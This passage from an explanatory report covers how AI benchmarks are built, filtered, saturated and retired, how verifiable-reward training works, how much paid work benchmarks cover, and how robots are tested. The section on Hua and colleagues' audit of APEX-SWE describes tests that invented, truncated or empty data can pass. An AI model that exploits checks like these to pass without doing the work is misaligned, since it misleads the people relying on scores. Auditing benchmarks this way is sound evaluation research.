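The remaining filters depend on how well AI systems already do. Benchmark makers have usually relied on human experts to supply the correct answers and a standard to aim for. This rules out tasks that no expert can do, such as unsolved mathematics problems, and leaves little room for tasks at which AI already beats experts. Leaving out the tasks at which AI beats experts makes AI look worse relative to people. For example, if AI outperformed accountants on half of their tasks, the accountants would win on every task in a benchmark made from the other half.

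Benchmark makers can grade tasks automatically without requiring that humans do them better than AI. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. PostTrainBench measures how effectively AI systems can improve other AI models through further training, and its scores can keep rising past the human level.

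A useful benchmark needs tasks of the right difficulty, because a test that all models pass or all models fail can't show which models are better. METR wrote that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could still bias the results.

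Many makers now use AI models to find such tasks:

- For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if it defeated every model in the screening test, including GPT-4o and o1.
- *Benchmarks in Leipzig* accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it.
- The developers of *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from company-style document collections, had 246 questions left after earlier checks. They set aside those that two leading AI agents both answered correctly, which left 133.
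- *APEX-Accounting* started with 599 candidate tasks. Leading models did well on most of them, so the developers kept only the hardest groups.

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles and games, is a well-known example of the same approach. Its makers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't.

Filtering in this way lowers scores by design. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warned that it can also remove whole skills that a task requires, because the screening model already performs them well. If models can reliably match invoices to payments, for example, a filtered accounting benchmark may contain no invoice matching, even though accountants do it every day.

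The filter can also keep faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question looks hard and stays in. This may partly explain why *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The flawed tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were also in problems that its model had often failed.

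Models that help choose the questions score even lower as a result. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's score, and could especially lower the scores of models built from the same base as the filtering model. Li has since measured the effect for benchmarks that use a panel of models. BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel solve. When the rest of the panel is at the threshold, one model's result decides whether the task stays, so the task is kept, and counts against that model, only if the model fails it. In Li's simulations on the full BigCodeBench, a model on a panel of eight scored about 4.1 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. On a panel of 96, the loss was only 0.4 points.

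Selecting questions by difficulty seems to affect systems' rankings less than their scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and its makers removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. Li compared systems on all the MMLU questions and on those that remained. Among systems that scored clearly above chance on the remaining questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as would if the same number of questions were removed at random.

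The difficulty filter has a larger effect on trends. Suppose 1,000 tasks are arranged from easiest to hardest. Last year's best model could do the first 500, and this year's can do the first 600. On a benchmark built last year from tasks 501 to 600, the best score would have risen from 0% to 100%, while the share of all 1,000 tasks that AI could do rose from 50% to 60%. The benchmark would have understated AI's ability at first, overstated it a year later, and exaggerated the progress in between. Real benchmarks cover a wider range of difficulty, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever their makers choose tasks just beyond what current models can do.

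### Retiring mastered tests

Once leading models get nearly the same high score, a benchmark no longer helps anyone choose between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call such a benchmark saturated. They compared the top five scores on each of 60 benchmarks using

$$S_{\text{index}} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. If the gap is half a standard error, the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the gap is two standard errors, it is 0.02, which they class as low.

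By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. The exact share of saturated benchmarks depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes its standard error ten times as large. With the usual formula, most benchmarks moved to a different category, but their order from most to least saturated stayed much the same.

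Saturated tests soon drop out of public comparisons. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 the firm removed MMLU-Pro, the mathematics test AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed another test and replaced three more with newer versions. In September, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. A later version of the index includes only a hard subset of one test, 40 of its 70 problems.

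Retiring tests that AI has mastered makes AI look worse in any average of current benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 95, 90, 50 and 25 on four tests, for an average of 65. Replacing the first test with one on which the model scores 15 lowers the average to 45, although the model is the same. This is reasonable for comparing the latest models, but it is misleading if someone reads the average as the share of useful work that AI can do, because people still need the mastered tasks done.

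### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Automatic grading also affects what models learn, because developers use it to reward success in training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used this method on a small model that had previously learned mainly to predict text. They gave it 5,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers, and each round of training went as follows:

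1. The model writes one solution to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A program compares the final answer with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. A second neural network estimates the reward the model was likely to get. If the estimate was 0.3, a correct answer counts as 0.7 better than expected and a wrong one as 0.3 worse.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the steps in better-than-expected solutions become more likely and those in worse-than-expected solutions become less likely. It limits the size of each change to keep the training stable.

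Sixty rounds took about three hours on one machine with eight processors. Nobody had to write example solutions or read the model's work, so a developer with more problems and more processors can repeat the process on a very large scale.

The method only works if the model sometimes succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that successes may be rare in this kind of training, and a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. Training questions therefore need a suitable difficulty too, and developers choose them much as benchmark makers do. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers training a model to search the web dropped questions that a model could answer from memory, that had doubtful reference answers, or that needed websites the search tool couldn't open. They kept a question if a strong model solved it at least 12.5 percentage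 points more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solved it.

As a result, models practise on the same kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. METR wrote in its January note that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark maker would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the AI companies do, which METR considers hard. Keeping a benchmark secret only partly prevents this problem. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham pointed out that a company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble someone else's hidden benchmark. The score would then be a weaker guide to performance on other work, even though no test question had leaked.

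In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Sudoku is easy to verify, but a new diet may take years to test. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify, and benchmark makers do this when they turn a job into a test item, for example by writing an answer key or a set of unit tests.

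Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones of the past decade have the first four properties. But if almost every popular benchmark is easy to verify, there are hardly any benchmarks of hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so the record can't show that AI learns those tasks more slowly. The training method gives a good reason to expect a difference, but measuring it requires tasks outside the usual benchmarks.

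### How far the training spreads

Yin and colleagues found that practice on gradable tasks also improved performance on other tasks. Without such gains, benchmark scores would be a poor guide to everything else. They compared the mathematics training with training on open-ended chat requests, which had no correct answers. In the chat version, the reward came from a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The table shows the results for the same small starting model.

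| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat, scored by a preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The mathematics problems contained almost no programming, yet the programming score rose by 24 points. Conversation also improved, but only about half as much as it did with chat training. The chat-trained model was almost as good at mathematics as the model trained on it. This counts against a simple reading of Wei's prediction, because developers can train a model on tasks without checkable answers and still improve its reasoning. The experiment is limited because the models were small and another language model judged the conversations. Part of the improvement in conversation may also come from a text predictor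 learning to answer requests at all.

Epoch AI has found signs of the same spread in much larger systems. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named, although companies probably didn't train them on it. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. Both tests use well-defined problems with checkable answers, so they show that skills carry over to unfamiliar content but don't measure whether those skills carry over to work that is hard to grade.

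In August 2026 Burnham wrote that it was less clear how well models do on tasks further from their training, including those that are harder to verify. He thought it entirely possible that models lose little performance on such tasks and are now improving at everything at once. Broad improvement could also come from companies adding many more kinds of task to the training. These two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that nobody has trained models on. To test them, researchers would need tasks that are far from the training data but not difficult for AI for other reasons, such as poor vision or missing information. These tests are among the hardest to build, because outsiders don't know what the companies train on and many of the best candidates are tasks that no program can grade.

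## How much paid work existing benchmarks cover

If benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to state and grade, their benchmarks should cluster in some kinds of work and miss others. Two groups checked this in 2026 by matching benchmark tasks to the work listed in O\*NET. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues published *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* in March, and Mercor published its benchmark map in October.

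Both groups measured coverage, the share of a target population that has at least some corresponding benchmark tasks. If $n_t$ is the number of benchmark tasks that match task $t$, $w_t$ is that task's weight in the population, and $k$ is the number of matches required, coverage is

$$C_k = \sum_t w_t \, \mathbf{1}[n_t \ge k]$$

The last term is 1 if task $t$ has at least $k$ matches and 0 otherwise. $C_k$ is the share of listed tasks that benchmarks cover if tasks are weighted equally, or the share of working time if they are weighted by hours. When coverage is low, any claim about the whole population relies heavily on extrapolation, although, as in the bus poll, leaving things out doesn't by itself make a result wrong.

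### Mapping 43 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, studied benchmarks for AI agents, systems that work through a task in steps using something like a web browser or a desktop computer. Their method had five steps:

1. They built two classifications from O\*NET. One divides work into 23 job families, then occupations, then tasks. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as "Getting Information".
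2. They collected 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in all, in which at least some tasks resembled real work.
3. From the larger benchmarks they drew tasks in batches of five until further batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks.
4. GPT-5 read the instructions for each task and listed every job family and skill that applied.
5. They compared the number of benchmark tasks in each category with US figures for employment and pay. They also had a Claude model label each O\*NET task as digital or physical.

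Two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen tasks to check the labels. Their agreement with GPT-5 was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills, though an appendix to the paper gives 92% and 93%.

Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues calculate that it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law makes up 0.3%, even though 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

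Benchmarks also test two skills, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", far more often than others. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how important the skill is to their job. The average across all 41 skills is 2.4%, so these two are about as common in real work as the average skill.

Yet the same study finds that benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 skills, or 85.4%. Coverage can be this high even when tasks are heavily skewed towards a few skills, because one matching example is enough to count a skill as covered. Suppose benchmark tasks have 1,000 skill labels in total. Two skills get 400 labels each, and 33 others share the remaining 200, about six each. Coverage is 85% if a skill needs one label, but only 5% if it needs ten. Benchmarks cover a smaller share of job families, 13 of the 23, or 56.5%. Skills are easier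 to cover than job families because they recur across occupations. A single accounting task can involve finding information, analysing it and coordinating with someone, but it may belong to only one job family.

More tasks of the same kind add little coverage. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks but covers two job families, while GDPval has 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and covers 11 job families.

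Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does, because researchers favour fields with clear instructions and easily checked results. This fits what benchmark makers say about their own choices. But the study did not measure how hard each field's tasks are to grade, so it can't separate this cause from others, such as the possibility that researchers know programming best. Another reason Wang and colleagues mention for the emphasis on software is that agents can use programs to do work in many other fields. They don't think this makes up for the gaps, because general programming tests miss much of what is specific to those fields.

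### Mercor's map

Mercor used a shorter list of 29 benchmarks and a stricter rule. It chose benchmarks that resembled real business tasks, that leading models had not yet mastered, and that had at least 25 public tasks. It exempted its own APEX benchmarks from the last condition because it could read their private tasks. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, mainly to keep software and research from dominating. A language model then matched each benchmark prompt to every O\*NET task that seemed to apply, and a task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

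By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. They cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations. On average, these 208 occupations have between four and five covered tasks, while a typical O\*NET occupation has about 20 in total.

Mercor also estimated that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. It used rough estimates from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues of the share of working time each task takes. Even if the covered tasks took twice as long as estimated, 80% of working hours would still go to tasks with little or no coverage.

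Part of that 90% is physical work, which benchmarks for computer-based agents could hardly test. But benchmarks cover little computer work too. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve using a computer. Even if all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks were among them, benchmarks would cover only about 16% of computer tasks.

The threshold of five prompts is also too low to measure precisely how well a system does a task. If a system succeeds on three of five prompts, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 23% to 88%, even if the prompts are a random sample of that task.

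### Lawyers and legal secretaries

To see which tasks get covered, Mercor used a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome varies with other factors. The model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_t + \beta_2 \log W_o$$

where $p$ is the probability that benchmarks cover task $t$ in occupation $o$. $E_t$ is 1 if the task is highly exposed to AI, in the sense that a language model could save substantial time on it, and 0 otherwise. $W_o$ is the occupation's wage bill, which is its average pay multiplied by its number of workers. Because the model uses the logarithm, doubling the wage bill from $1 billion to $2 billion changes the odds of coverage by the same factor as doubling it from $10 billion to $20 billion.

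Among tasks equally exposed to AI, benchmarks were more likely to cover those in occupations with larger wage bills. Mercor gives the example of law, where benchmarks heavily cover the AI-exposed tasks of lawyers but hardly any tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed. Mercor concludes that AI researchers are starting with the largest labour markets and neglecting many smaller, middle-income office jobs.

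The link between coverage and wages could also come from how Mercor chose the benchmarks, because it prioritized economically valuable tasks. It also left out benchmarks that models had already mastered. If legal secretaries' tasks are easier for AI, the benchmarks that contained them may have been excluded for that reason. And because a wage bill combines pay with the number of workers, the regression can't show whether benchmark makers favor large occupations or well-paid ones.

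This result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' view that benchmarks do not follow economic value, partly because the two groups counted different things. Three job families illustrate the difference.

| Job family | Digital share of work (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
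| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

Law looks neglected when you count examples but well covered when you count occupations, because a few dozen legal prompts can give five occupations at least one covered task each. Mercor also capped software benchmarks in its list, which makes every other field more prominent.

Mercor has a commercial interest in finding that most work has no benchmark, because it sells new ones. Its chief executive describes a business that supplies evaluations and training data to AI developers and other companies (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). In March, Mercor (2026) wrote that the big cloud companies would need to spend "hundreds of billions" on building simulated workplaces for AI. The university group had already found a similar skew, which makes the broad result more credible,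 but Mercor adapted its labelling method from that group, so the two studies could share some errors.

### How much the results depend on the method

Any benchmark missing from the list can only lower measured coverage. Mercor calls its results provisional for this reason and says the size of the bias is hard to bound. Both groups also left out tests in which a model answers a question in a single step. Wang and colleagues note that many fields with few agent benchmarks already have good single-step tests of simple subtasks. Neither study would count a set of questions about contract law as coverage of legal work, although it is some evidence of how well a model can do that work.

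The choice of list also affects breadth. Wang and colleagues used more benchmarks than Mercor and required only one matching task, so they should have covered more job families, but they covered 13 of 23 and Mercor covered 16 of 22. The difference must come from which benchmarks each group included or from how the language models assigned labels.

The shares of examples also depend on how many tasks Wang and colleagues sampled from each benchmark. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) account for 68% of the 72,342 tasks they collected but only 14% of those they sampled, so counting every task would have given these three far more weight. The sampling rule is reasonable, since thousands of nearly identical shopping tasks add little information, but a figure such as 1.4% for management cannot be interpreted without it.

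Mercor's cap per job family lowers measured coverage most in software, but its effect on the total is limited because computing is a small part of the economy. Computer and mathematical work makes up 7.6% of employment, a rough guide to its share of hours. If coverage of this work went from none to all of it, the uncovered share would fall from 90% to about 82%.

Leaving out mastered benchmarks could matter more. A mastered benchmark is useful evidence that models can do the tasks it covers, but Mercor's rule treats a task with only mastered benchmarks the same as one nobody has tested. Mercor acknowledges that this may understate coverage of work that is easier for AI, but doesn't estimate by how much.

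Mistakes by the labelling models are a bigger problem for rare categories than for common ones. The 0.3% for law is about 58 of the 19,179 examples in Wang and colleagues' comparison. That total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task can count in several families. At a rate of 0.3%, a random check of 90 tasks would probably include no legal tasks, so 90% overall agreement is little evidence that the legal labels are accurate. Some tasks also have no single right label, such as Wang and colleagues' example of "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. Still, if GPT-5 had missed half of the legal examples, the true share would be only 0.6%.

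O\*NET is incomplete, which affects both studies. *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, whose researchers asked workers in six occupations about their daily duties and found about 13 missing tasks per occupation. Unless existing benchmarks test these tasks, true coverage is lower than either study suggests.

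The exact percentages could easily change, but it is fairly certain that benchmarks cover only a small part of paid work. To raise coverage from 10% to 50% of working hours, the benchmarks missing from Mercor's list would have to cover four times as much working time as the 29 on it.

### A matching label and a realistic task

A match with O\*NET shows only that a benchmark task concerns the same subject as the work. A bookkeeper's job reduced to a page of typed records and a request for one number would still match a bookkeeping task. Wang and colleagues say on their project website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that some benchmark tasks look like real work but require little knowledge of the field or only a few skills. In their data, 27.0% of tasks need a single skill, and most tasks outside computer, business and office work involve no more than six steps.

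Hua and colleagues, in their paper on benchmarks for knowledge work, offer a way to examine this gap. They recommend that benchmark makers report four things:

- the kind of work the task represents;
- the conditions under which the system does it, including the materials and tools it gets;
- what the work must produce for the next person or system to use;
- which parts of that product the score checks.

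Two benchmarks can match on the first item and differ on all the others. One question in OfficeQA Pro, for example, requires an inflation-adjusted comparison of US defence spending from figures in old Treasury publications. This is clearly an analyst's work, but the score depends only on the final number. A model could get full marks by recalling the answer from its training data without opening the documents, while an analyst's manager would want to see the sources and the calculation.

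Hua and colleagues found a more serious gap in APEX-SWE, one of Mercor's own benchmarks. One task asks for a script that uploads a file of user records to an online storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first record, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed the tests. After the researchers added one line comparing the records, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

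They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark. In 13 of the tasks, a system could submit wrong data and still pass every test. Most of these 13 require a collection of records, whereas the tasks with complete checks usually require a single record or value. In one case, a script could pass all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting that it had archived no support tickets, without opening the ticket system. Two researchers coded the tasks separately, agreed on 21 of the 25, and settled the other four using written definitions.

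The audit shows what the tests would accept, not how often AI systems submit wrong data. The scores may therefore be accurate for systems that make an honest attempt. But a coverage map would include these prompts as evidence about record-keeping, even though the tests for over half of the tasks don't check whether all the records are right.

Hua and colleagues treat an omission as a fault only if the instructions or the benchmark's stated purpose require what the score ignores. They call this an evaluation gap, which the maker should fix by adding a check or making a narrower claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider workplace, such as a manager's signature on a finished report, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is then valid for the benchmark's purpose but can't show that the system could handle the whole process.

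Benchmarks that cover the same occupations can produce different results. Mercor wrote new, private tasks for the 44 occupations in GDPval, and five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on them than on the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have trained on material similar to the public tasks, but the two sets would look the same on a coverage map based on occupations.

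## Physical, tacit and interpersonal tasks

In August 2026 Epoch AI suggested testing whether AI can guide a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor, a task that did not yet seem within AI's reach. Such a test would be hard to build. Someone would have to supply a broken machine and break it again after every attempt. An experienced mechanic may recognise a worn bearing by its sound but be unable to describe the sound in writing. The result would also depend on the technician, who may misunderstand an instruction or be too embarrassed to ask about it.

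Much of the work that benchmarks leave out is physical, depends on tacit skill (knowledge people can't fully put into words), or involves dealing with other people.

### Why these tasks rarely become benchmarks

A physical test needs a robot, a room and someone to reset the room after each attempt. If a task takes ten minutes and the reset takes five, a hundred attempts occupy one robot for 25 hours, and testing nine models takes more than nine days. A software benchmark can run hundreds of attempts at once. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives the demands of physical testing as one reason why robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards.

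The results also depend on the equipment. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on several robot bodies, mostly simulated, and varied how the models controlled them. A model could set the motors directly, write a control program, or give orders to a policy, a separate program trained to turn camera images or simple commands into movement. The score depended as much on the body and the control method as on the model. Small changes to the starting conditions mattered too. When the four-legged robot sometimes began on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

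The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, but can't say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi gave the formula that a cyclist follows to stay upright, which relates the sharpness of each turn to the bicycle's speed and tilt. Cyclists don't know the formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

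A benchmark's instructions and grading rules can't include everything a skilled worker knows. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but a grading program needs a measurement. Experts could judge the results instead, though this costs more and they may disagree.

Interpersonal tasks need people, who can't be reset between attempts. Someone who has heard a sales pitch once will react differently the second time, so each attempt needs a new participant. What counts as success may also be unclear. If a salesperson talks a customer into a phone contract that the customer regrets, the employer may still be satisfied.

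### How researchers measure physical skill

Simulation avoids most of the expense. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, contains 1,000 simulated everyday activities. Its makers chose these activities by surveying more than 1,400 people about what they would want a robot to do for them, so its sampling frame is unusually close to the tasks people would delegate.

BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts away three of four plates scores 0.75 without finishing the task. Partial credit helps separate weak systems that would otherwise all score zero, but it makes a Q-score higher than the rate at which the robot completes tasks.

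RoboArena tests policies on real robot arms of the same type in laboratories at several universities. Evaluators there choose their own tasks and rooms, run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and record which did better. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. This makes differences between rooms part of the sample rather than a nuisance. However, the ranking doesn't show how often even the best policy succeeds. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the start-up Spirit AI said its model was the first from China to lead the ranking.

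Developers of self-driving cars often count how far a car travels between interventions by a human driver. This measure comes from real journeys, so no one has to design the tasks, but it depends heavily on where the cars go. Suppose a car needs help every 1,000 miles on motorways and every 50 miles in cities. If half its miles are on motorways, it averages about 95 miles between interventions. If 90% are, it averages about 345, so a company could more than triple its figure by changing its routes.

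### What simulation removes

Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models decided what to do, because controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second and the models produced fewer than one. Without the pause, many attempts would have failed just because the models reacted too slowly. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a trial in which GPT-6 Astra tried to steer a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second and kept it going for only five seconds.

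Simulated materials may also behave differently from real ones. A model can succeed by exploiting an error in how the simulator handles water, or fail because of one. The benchmark Robots' Last Exam checked for such errors on three tasks (pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag). GPT-6 Astra wrote control programs in simulation, and the same programs were then run on a real two-armed robot. According to a Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the real robot succeeded 85.6% of the time, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

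That is a fairly small loss, but the conditions were favourable because the developers had matched the cameras, grippers and dimensions of the two settings, and the tasks were short. A robot in an ordinary home would also face poor lighting, pets, and objects that nobody had modelled.

### The newest results

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and details.

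The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

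An average over such different tasks depends on which ones the test's designers included. With two more tasks as hard as the laundry, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in 61 of 120 attempts, or 51%.

Robots' Last Exam tests models on longer jobs in simulated workplaces, such as making a latte from grinding the beans to pouring the milk. Its developers picked 5,070 tasks from O\*NET that robots might do, then used staff manuals, recipes and videos of workers to turn some of them into tests. In the first round, nine models attempted 16 complete jobs once each. With two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When the models had to control the arms and joints of a simulated robot, none completed any jobs.

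The same benchmark tests 80 separate steps from these jobs, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of the steps but only two of the 16 jobs. In a complete job, each step starts from the state the model left after the previous one, so loosely packed coffee grounds can cause later steps to fail.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), has a much higher headline figure. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, using a second model to keep track of the overall job (凤凰网, 2026, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*). DeepMind called this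 a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line.

The 96% figure is good evidence that the robot can do this job in a real factory, but the job is narrow and repetitive. Even in a job like this, the remaining 4% could matter. If the figure applies to each bracket and the robot handles one a minute, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

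DeepMind's results on other tasks are more uneven. According to a second report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. The earlier baseline had failed at both every time. Gemini Robotics 2, an earlier model, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. If a benchmark included only one of those two tasks, the robot's measured skill with bulbs would depend heavily on which one.

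Older results show how far models' physical skills lagged behind their software skills. In January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. It estimated almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, on its main suite of mostly software and research tasks. The coffee figure is only a rough indication, because METR mentioned it in a single line without describing the trials.

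Top models also scored only about 40% on Epoch AI's furniture-manual test. The test required no robot, so slow or clumsy movement can't explain the low score. Physical work is difficult partly because it requires understanding what is in front of you.

### Do Moravec's and Polanyi's observations still hold?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, because animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find perception easy because their brains are well adapted to it, which hides how complicated it is.

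People now often state Moravec's paradox in terms of computing power. For example, Ma writes in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* that reasoning needs little computation and sensorimotor skill needs a lot. That version no longer fits well, since the models that reason best take enormous amounts of computation to train and run.

Moravec's comparison of abilities has held up better. AI systems can write proofs at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they couldn't load a simulated washing machine. But physical tasks are no longer all hard for them. Every model in Artificial Analysis's test walked the humanoid to its goal in every navigation attempt. In separate trials on a real robot arm, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The hardest tasks for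 current systems seem to involve precise contact, soft materials or a long series of dependent steps.

The gap is also closing quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete a set of robot-dog tasks by itself because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the human participants had managed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

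The economist David Autor applied Polanyi's idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that programmers could automate a task only if they could write down its rules, so computers had replaced routine work such as bookkeeping calculations but not work that needs flexibility, judgment or common sense. Autor wrote that engineers could get around this problem by simplifying the surroundings until simple rules are enough, as on an assembly line, or by having a machine learn the rules from examples.

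Learning from examples has since worked better than many specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots learned to do both by vision alone. A person operated the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times and a model learned from the recordings, so nobody had to put the skill into words.

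Polanyi's observation is still a good reason to expect benchmarks to miss a skill, though it is no longer a good reason to think that AI can't learn it. Recordings can teach a robot to spread peanut butter, but they don't provide a rule for grading the result.

Some knowledge that seems tacit is easy to state. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands once it was told to hold the handles. The model would therefore have passed a benchmark with detailed instructions and failed one with brief instructions. Most people don't need to be told to hold a pot by its handles, so the brief version better predicts how the model would do in an ordinary kitchen.

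### Do better text models make better robot controllers?

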